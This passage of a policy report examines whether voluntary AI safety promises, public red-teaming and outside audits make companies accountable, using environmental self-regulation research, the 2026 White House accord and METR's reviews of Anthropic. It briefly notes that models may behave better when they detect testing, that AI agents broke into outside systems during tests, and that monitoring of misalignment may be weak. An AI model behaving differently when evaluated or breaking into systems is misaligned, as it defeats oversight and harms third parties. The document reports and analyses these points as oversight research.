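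The problem is worse when several companies sign, because legislators usually threaten an industry rather than a single company. Suppose sixteen companies sign, the law would cost each of them 100, and complying costs each of them 20. If each company that breaks its promise makes the law about two percentage points more likely, breaking it saves that company 20 and adds only about 2 to its expected costs, even if everybody notices. All sixteen would be better off if they all complied than under the law, but each does better by leaving compliance to the others. The companies that joined Climate Challenge late behaved much as this reasoning would predict.

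The model also predicts that companies will weaken promises that are expensive to keep when a law becomes less likely. Several AI companies did weaken theirs in 2025 and 2026, after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order. This is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic blamed its competitors for the change and the threat of a law was not falling in California or the European Union.

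### Inspectors matter more than ultimatums

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones complied better with the law after committing to regulate themselves. They found that companies do not simply behave best when a regulator threatens them directly.

Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

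This doesn't necessarily contradict Segerson and Miceli. Their model explains why companies sign, whereas Short and Toffel studied what companies did afterwards. A manager who signs to escape a particular penalty has achieved that aim on the day of signing, and so has less reason to keep the commitment than one who volunteers in an industry full of inspectors. In that industry, someone will probably check, and competitors can't easily save money by cheating. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also be more conscientious, which could explain part of the difference.

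Programmes that reward members with less oversight could therefore undermine themselves. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which certification effectively lets a firm delay inspections and possible fines. This attracts members but removes some of the surveillance that made American sites follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

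The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of industry self-regulation and government regulation working together. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess each other's safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who cite his work, attribute much of the difference between its results and those of Responsible Care to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

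Private certifiers can do some of the checking. ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment, requires an independent certifier to confirm that a company complies. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average and that they improved further after adopting it, whereas Responsible Care had attracted dirtier companies. Verification may have discouraged companies that wanted to use certification to hide poor performance. But it doesn't guarantee honesty, because a trial in India found that the honesty of pollution auditors depends heavily on who pays them.

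King and Lenox's study also seems to have influenced the programme it criticised. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal government report credited their research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. Outside researchers could thus put pressure on an industry they had no power to punish, but they needed ten years of data that companies were legally required to report.

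### How much of this applies to AI?

The programmes differed in who could check on members and who could act on what they found:

| Programme | Who checked | Who could act | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | The companies themselves | The trade association, which never expelled anyone | More pollution than comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Anyone, through public data | Nobody, under the programme itself | Disputed |
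| Climate Challenge | The Department of Energy, from companies' own reports | Nobody | Early joiners improved, late joiners did not |
| ISO 14001 | Independent certifiers | Certifiers, by refusing a certificate | Improvement |
| Nuclear power institute | Industry assessors | A regulator that could close a plant | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |

Public data alone was not enough. Anyone could look up how much pollution a Responsible Care member released, but members did no better than other companies. Programmes worked better when an outsider checked and somebody could act on the result. According to King, effective programmes have both features and a forum where members can revise the rules. These features resemble the parts of Bovens's definition of accountability, although the researchers were measuring pollution rather than testing a theory of accountability.

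Few AI programmes have had even the beginnings of such arrangements. In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University identified 634 AI soft law programmes published worldwide up to 2019, including principles, standards and codes of conduct. Only about three in ten mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The share that used one may be even smaller, because a programme can describe a mechanism and never use it. The survey predates the White House and Seoul promises, but neither created an outside body with power over the signatories.

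The most advanced AI, like nuclear power, comes from a small number of companies, and one company's disaster could damage all the others. But regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI companies face. An AI company that spent an extra month on safety might lose customers to a rival, while a power company did not. The United States also has no AI regulator with the nuclear commission's power to shut down an unsafe operation.

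Measurement is a greater obstacle. A pound of a given chemical is the same whichever factory releases it, and King and Lenox could estimate how many pounds a plant of a certain size would release. AI has no comparable unit. The number of harmful answers a chatbot gives depends on what people ask it, how hard they try and what the judges consider harmful, as the DEF CON results showed. The chemical plants stayed open for years, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months, so a falling failure rate may reflect a different product rather than a better-behaved company. The worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, may not have happened, so there may be nothing to count.

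King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies and warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. Wang and colleagues had only 16 AI companies, and a sample that small could miss even a useful effect. The lack of proof that AI promises worked is therefore weaker evidence of failure than the chemical studies provide.

Public chatbots are easier for outsiders to check than factory emissions, because anyone can question a chatbot without the company's permission. The Gray Swan contests have already produced failure rates for named models under similar conditions. Researchers could run the same tests every few months on models from companies that signed and companies that didn't, keeping some questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them. A model might still behave better because it detected that it was being tested, and the tests wouldn't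 show what companies did with their unreleased models. Even so, the results would be closer to the emissions data that exposed Responsible Care than any count of published policies would be.

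## Does taking part win companies trust and weaken the case for regulation?

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care let dirty chemical companies relax because it shielded them from criticism. Critics of AI tests and promises make a similar accusation when they call these regulatory theatre, meaning visible oversight that reassures an audience without changing the risk. They claim that people trust a company more because it took part, and that people then feel less need for binding rules. Either claim could be true without the other. Voters might admire a company for letting hackers attack its chatbot and still want a law, or they might distrust every AI company but feel that a voluntary programme has made a law less urgent.

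### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

Sociologists and legal scholars were explaining empty compliance long before AI testing began. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why researchers kept finding large gaps between an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments and policies, and its daily work. Staff often broke the rules, and inspections were too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures not only to coordinate work but also because society considers them proper. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

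Following such rules strictly can get in the way of the work, so organisations let what they do differ from the policy they display. This gap is called decoupling. Close inspection would expose it, so managers and outsiders rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will copy each other's safety policies even where these suit their business badly, and avoid outside checks on whether the policies work. The White House promises fit this prediction fairly well. All 16 signatories joined a government consortium, but only two showed that they shared information with the government. The private tests of 2025 fit less well. OpenAI repeatedly strengthened its safeguards and let UK AISI attack them again, which a company that wanted only the appearance of testing would be unlikely to do.

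The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. He argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's control systems instead of its work, which often produced comfort rather than knowledge. Organisations could respond by decoupling, or staff could reorganise their work around whatever auditors could check. If Power is right, AI companies will set up plenty of committees and sign-offs but make less progress on dangers that are hard to measure. Their safety frameworks somewhat fit this pattern, since SaferAI scored the best passages much higher for governance than for analysing risks, though governance may simply be the easier task.

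The law can reward companies for only appearing to police themselves. American courts and regulators often reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme, as Krawiec explained in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). But the outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and a judge can't easily tell whether it worked, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore reduce its liability with a convincing imitation. Honest companies end up producing the same paperwork, because they would look bad in court without it. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but objects to a legal reward that doesn't distinguish them from the others.

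AI companies got publicity but no legal protection from appearing at DEF CON, so Krawiec's argument applies better to what courts might do later. If courts start to accept red-teaming as proof of care without specifying how thorough it must be, companies will have a new reason to spend little on it.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues made a similar criticism of AI red-teaming in early 2024. Testers found risky or harmful behaviour in all six of the exercises they reviewed, but no developer decided against releasing the model. Developers of models that the public could already use often gave few details of what they had changed, so it was hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks.

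Feffer and colleagues suggest why nobody stopped a release. Employees who test their own company's model have a conflict of interest and may never recommend holding it back. Outsiders might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

A developer can fix a flaw before release or reasonably judge it minor, so the fact that all six releases went ahead doesn't prove that the tests were just for show. The lack of detail about fixes is a more serious problem.

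Of the 104 research papers the review also covered, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaking private information. If companies divide their efforts the same way, they can truthfully advertise a lot of testing while doing little about the dangers that worry people most.

Feffer and colleagues found that in every exercise, red-teaming had revealed problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They called it "security theater" only when it was offered as an answer to every worry that regulators have about AI. After reading public comments sent to NIST, they concluded that talk of red-teaming was doing more to soothe regulators than to offer them a concrete solution.

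The review describes the period of GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, and some of its complaints are out of date. Government institutes have since retested repairs, and contests have produced failure rates for named models. Developers have also become more willing to stop. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. Companies disclosed in the same month that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, but a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had also drawn wide attention to the dangers of AI, so the tests may not be the only reason for the pause. Confusion over what red-teaming is has lasted longer. Kennedy and colleagues favour public exercises, but they wrote in 2025 that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

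### Does a test win trust?

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews earlier research on websites and AI systems and finds no agreement on whether certificates and safety labels make people trust a product more. Seals of approval on shopping sites made customers more trusting, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. A 2008 study also found no effect, though its participants may not have known what the label meant.

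Another study in the same review found that labels raise trust in a system only if its trustworthiness is below a certain level. If endorsed tests work in the same way, the company with the least trustworthy model gains the most from taking part. But customers see a label when they decide whether to use a product, while few people who open a chatbot are thinking about a test held at a convention in Las Vegas. Endorsed tests may have more influence on officials and journalists, who follow them.

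AI companies don't seem to have won the trust of the American public. In Verasight's poll *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model is safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic.

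A single poll can't show how much lower trust would have been without the tests and promises. The other 56% said they didn't know enough to choose between the government and Anthropic. An official announcement could matter most to these people, since they have little other information.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws?

The claim that taking part weakens the case for regulation has better evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. The experiments tested how they responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to restrain themselves. Audubon, an American bird-conservation society, helped the researchers reach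 the activists. The strict laws that companies might hope to avoid through such programmes included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

People who dislike regulation may pay more attention to companies' good deeds. A survey could therefore find that people who know about the good deeds support regulation less, even if the deeds changed nobody's mind. An experiment can rule this out because the researchers decide what each participant hears.

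Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The effect on activists and officials is perhaps surprising, because they should be better than most voters at spotting an inadequate promise.

Even a small loss of support for a law could outweigh the benefit of a modest voluntary programme. Suppose a law would bring the public a benefit of 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 30. A voluntary programme brings a benefit of 10 if no law passes. If the law's chances stay at 30%, the public can expect a total benefit of 37. If they fall to 20%, it can expect only 28, less than the 30 it could expect without the programme. A fall of about eight percentage points, to 22%, would cancel the programme's whole benefit. Opinion doesn't translate directly into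 legislative votes, but officials were among the people whose views changed.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that when companies announce they have adopted a practice voluntarily, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for requiring it by law can also increase, although the effect depends on people's politics. People might conclude from the announcement that companies are already dealing with the problem, or they might learn for the first time that there is a problem.

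The two sets of results may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies were already doing. A voluntary promise could make a stricter law seem unnecessary but a law that matches the promise seem reasonable. California and the European Union passed laws of the matching kind when they required safety frameworks, which companies had already published voluntarily. On this view, AI companies' promises would help to bring about laws that copy them, while making tougher laws harder to pass.

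Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI promises. The closest study is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to compare pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but government over company control by only about 3. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

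People also gave the company-run plans an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, so many of them would accept self-regulation even if it wasn't their first choice, and a voluntary promise might satisfy them. But the participants were comparing plans, not responding to a promise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a promise would make them less interested in a law.

An American poll found a much larger gap. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed preferred required reviews of AI, while 22% preferred voluntary ones. The institute campaigns on the issue, and it asked people to choose directly between two options. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants had to weigh three features at once, which may explain why they cared less about who was in charge.

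Another question in the AI Policy Institute poll more closely resembles the experiments on environmental programmes. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. Offering a milder option thus reduced support for the strict one, as Malhotra and colleagues would expect. But voters might find a company's promise less reassuring than compulsory safeguards.

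### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms both events, but its details make it harder to conclude that the accord displaced the bill.

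Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to give the board access at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The White House released the accord later that day.

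Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing variety of state AI laws. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described disputes over how far a law should go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. At 4.43 on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. AI legislation was therefore in serious trouble before the accord became public.

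The accord could still have influenced the senators. Officials and companies must have prepared it beforehand, and senators may have known it was coming. The two events could also share a cause. An administration that dislikes regulation would naturally prefer a voluntary accord, and its allies in the Senate would block a compulsory scheme, even if neither decision affected the other. Better evidence of influence would be a senator who supported a bill, dropped it after the signing and gave the accord as the reason.

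The accord gave opponents of a law something to cite. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, would not commit to legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." His answer is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan described, in which confidence and good faith take the place of inspection.

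Other politicians were not reassured. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock-market listings would restrain themselves voluntarily. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for compulsory testing in a newspaper article published the same day. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 promises were also meant to last only until regulation arrived. Cruz's objection blocked only a faster route to passing the bill. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to continue pushing for it.

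### The case for public exercises

Kennedy and colleagues argue that governments should run more public tests. In their view, AI developers share responsibility for safety with public bodies and with the businesses that build products on AI models. But most people who can test AI on a large scale work for the developers. A small business may have no testers and trust that the model it bought is safe. Public tests can provide checks that such businesses couldn't otherwise afford. They also let a government draw on its whole population, including people who would notice harms that a developer's staff would miss. And they give the public some say in what counts as a harm.

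The exercises they studied support part of this. Singapore let regional specialists decide which stereotypes mattered. ARIA evidently found some very capable testers through open enrolment, and they later succeeded at CAMLIS and presumably improved with practice.

However, some of the people who wrote the paper, including Rumman Chowdhury and Reva Schwartz, helped to run the exercises. They have shown convincingly that a public body can organise such a test. Whether the test fulfils the body's duty to the public depends on what happens afterwards, and NIST never published the CAMLIS findings.

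Public tests could make people trust AI companies less. A student who has spent 50 minutes getting false answers from a chatbot may be slower to believe chatbots afterwards. Officials who have watched a model fail may have a better idea of what a law should require. Organisers could check for both effects by questioning participants before an event, just after it and a few months later.

Zuri, the student who thought the companies at DEF CON were just harvesting data, could be right even if everyone learned something. Participants did useful work for some of the world's richest companies. The organisers made the exchange fairer by also releasing the conversations to the public. But the participants never learned whether they had made the chatbots safer or only supplied free data.

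### Who gains the trust, and have they earned it?

Companies and governments want different kinds of trust from these events. A company wants people to believe that its products are safe and its conduct responsible. A government wants people to believe that somebody is in charge. Either can earn that belief or get it for nothing:

| | Earned | Unearned |
|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent | A company whose model had hardly any safeguards got the same credit as the others at DEF CON |
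| Government | UK AISI published its own mistakes after the July 2026 incident | The White House announced that DEF CON would help companies to fix flaws, but never showed that it had |

A rough way to tell the difference is to ask whether people would still approve if they knew everything the organisers know. OpenAI's customers would probably think no worse of it for having had two flaws and fixed them. Customers of the company with the unprotected model might feel misled, unless the company could show it had a good reason to supply a research version.

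Governments may underestimate how much they stand to lose when companies gain trust they haven't earned. In the Verasight poll, about twice as many people trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic. When a government endorses a company's test, people extend some of their trust in the government to the company, and the government may lose that trust if the test turns out to have been meaningless.

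The endorsement also gives officials a reason not to scrutinise companies closely. A minister who has announced a successful programme can't easily name a company that ignored its findings without admitting that the programme failed to make the company act. Both the company and the government benefit from silence, even if neither asked the other for it.

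## Can outside auditors make a voluntary promise checkable?

An outside auditor might end this silence, since it has no successful programme to protect. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord of 29 September 2026 includes an outside check. The value of this check depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what happens after a bad report.

### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is two pages long, one of which is signatures. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed it. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

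Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover risks such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
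2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** who assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also called it "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). People can blame a company for breaking a morally binding promise only if they find out that it did.

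The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

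Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has found anything, because auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That warning sounds more like a regulator's than anything in the accord does, but the accord gives the task force no penalties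 to impose.

### What the text leaves open

The accord and the December dates answer the most important questions about the audits only in part:

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, which does the hiring |
| Who pays? | Not specified, but presumably the company |
| Who is qualified, and what counts as independent? | Not specified |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Not specified; the companies will set minimum internal standards and meet regularly to agree on best practice |
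| Who reads the report? | A committee of the company's own board |
| What follows a bad report? | The committee should make sure that the company fixes the problems, with no deadline or penalty |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. The other might agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the largest risks, and customers could mistake the favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by another auditor for Federal News Network, makes a similar case and adds that such rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The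 gaps they describe are real, though both auditors have a commercial interest in the rules they propose.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the White House's December statement, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". An auditor could truthfully report that every alarm works and every committee meets on time without testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which is the kind of auditing Michael Power warned about.

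The auditor also reports to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the accord obliges that committee to tell the government or the public what the auditor found. In Bovens's terms, the committee is the forum, and it has some power, since a board can delay a product or dismiss a chief executive. But directors usually have to look after shareholders, who may lose a lot of money from a delay. The power can also be difficult to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within five days.

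### Why it matters who pays

An auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. Suppose an auditor expects to make a profit of $1 million a year from an AI company for five more years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, which costs the auditor $2 million on average. A soft report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $8 million in lost business elsewhere, so its average cost is $400,000, a fifth of the harsh report's.

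There are two ways to change this. If somebody else chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor no longer loses anything by writing a harsh report, and even a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make honesty the better choice. Or somebody can recheck the auditor's work often enough to raise the chance of exposure above 25%. This matters even when the auditor isn't corrupt, because audits involve many close calls, and an auditor who decides each of them in the client's favour can end up with a very misleading report.

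The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The most polluting plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

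The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- engineers from independent institutions measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants;
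- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. They found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked a passing number instead of measuring.

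Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction, but one that came mainly from the plants that polluted most. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a general rule in 2015.

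The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Its results also depended on conditions that the AI accord lacks. Gujarat had numerical limits on pollution, and an engineer could repeat a measurement with ordinary equipment. Its regulator could act on an honest audit by fining or closing a plant, and tended to punish the most extreme violations, which probably explains why the worst polluters cut back most. If the reports had gone only to a committee of each plant's directors, the auditors might have become just as honest without making the air much cleaner.

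The Gujarat findings about auditors should carry over to AI better than those about pollution. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let a body such as CAISI assign the auditors and recheck some of their work. They wouldn't need a law, but the auditors would have to see confidential material, and only a few organisations have the skills. The accord now resembles the system that Gujarat replaced, except that the auditors in Gujarat at least reported to the regulator.

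### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give staff of METR, the non-profit that keeps the list of safety frameworks, access similar to an employee's. The announcement mentions the accord, but Anthropic had promised this kind of access before signing it. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

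OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how models behave.

The terms of these arrangements determine what the public can learn:

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One confidential report | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
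| Company veto on publication | Yes | No | No; the assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Any part of the review | Some non-public information | Confidential information |
| Delays | Possible, given the veto | None announced | OpenAI may request them |

Giving up the veto is a real concession, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, presents it as the main news. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are the best Anthropic offers, not its usual ones. The scopes OpenAI agrees with assessors could matter more than its power to redact, because readers can see that a passage is missing from a report but may never learn about a question the assessor wasn't allowed to ask.

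Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors, and they work for an agency that can punish it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

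METR depends less directly on money from the companies it evaluates than a hired auditor does. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive the loss of any single company's cooperation. But *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which criticises independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, points out that evaluators also want companies to invite them back and that their donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator funded by donations can still have a conflict of interest, though a donor with shares in Anthropic is less likely to see a draft report than Anthropic is.

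The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would fill several of the accord's gaps. More than 100 people signed it in September. Under its conditions, AI companies would not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find. The evaluators would have full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator looks hard to reconcile with the condition against other significant business, since the two companies announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025.

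### What a reviewer can say in public

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show what the public gains when an outsider reads a company's confidential documents. Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. In August 2026 it reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the full internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems.

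Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that the public version left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

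That last finding is the most useful one, because no outsider could have reached it from the published report. The public still can't see the examples and has to trust METR's judgement of them instead of Anthropic's, but METR at least doesn't sell the models.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. This counts in Anthropic's favour, given how critical the review was. But the public sees only the reviews that companies don't veto, so one published review can't show how often a company would use its veto.

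METR had more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

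Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so an auditor who checked only for a match would have approved it. But the wording left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR could suggest more informative wording because it had seen the private figures.

Redactions are easier to accept when someone independent has read the missing text. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have done little to help the public understand the risk. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended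 on the missing information. Giving an accord auditor the same right would place almost no burden on the company, but the accord doesn't require it.

### The accord against the five tests

By early December 2026, the accord had produced more commitments than results:

| Test | What the companies promised | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | To announce a timetable for controls; nothing about publishing audits | No audit published under the accord |
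| Attribution | Six named companies, each with its own auditor | No findings to attribute |
| Remediation | An internal team and a board committee to make sure that problems are fixed | No repair reported under the accord |
| Tracking over time | One board review, which the companies "will aim" to hold; no schedule for repeat audits | One follow-up meeting, which set the dates |
| Consequences | None | None |

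It would be unfair to fail the companies for work that isn't due yet. The follow-up meeting is also an improvement on 2023, when the White House set no deadlines for the companies to show they had kept their promises. But only the blanks in the last column can be filled in later, so the accord would still fail on publication and consequences even if every company met every deadline.

METR's reviews do better, especially on publication and attribution, but they come from separate agreements that only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have made. The companies may count their embedded evaluators as the auditors they promised to hire. That would satisfy the wording of the promise, which allows an "auditor or evaluator", even if nobody checked each of a company's controls against a standard.

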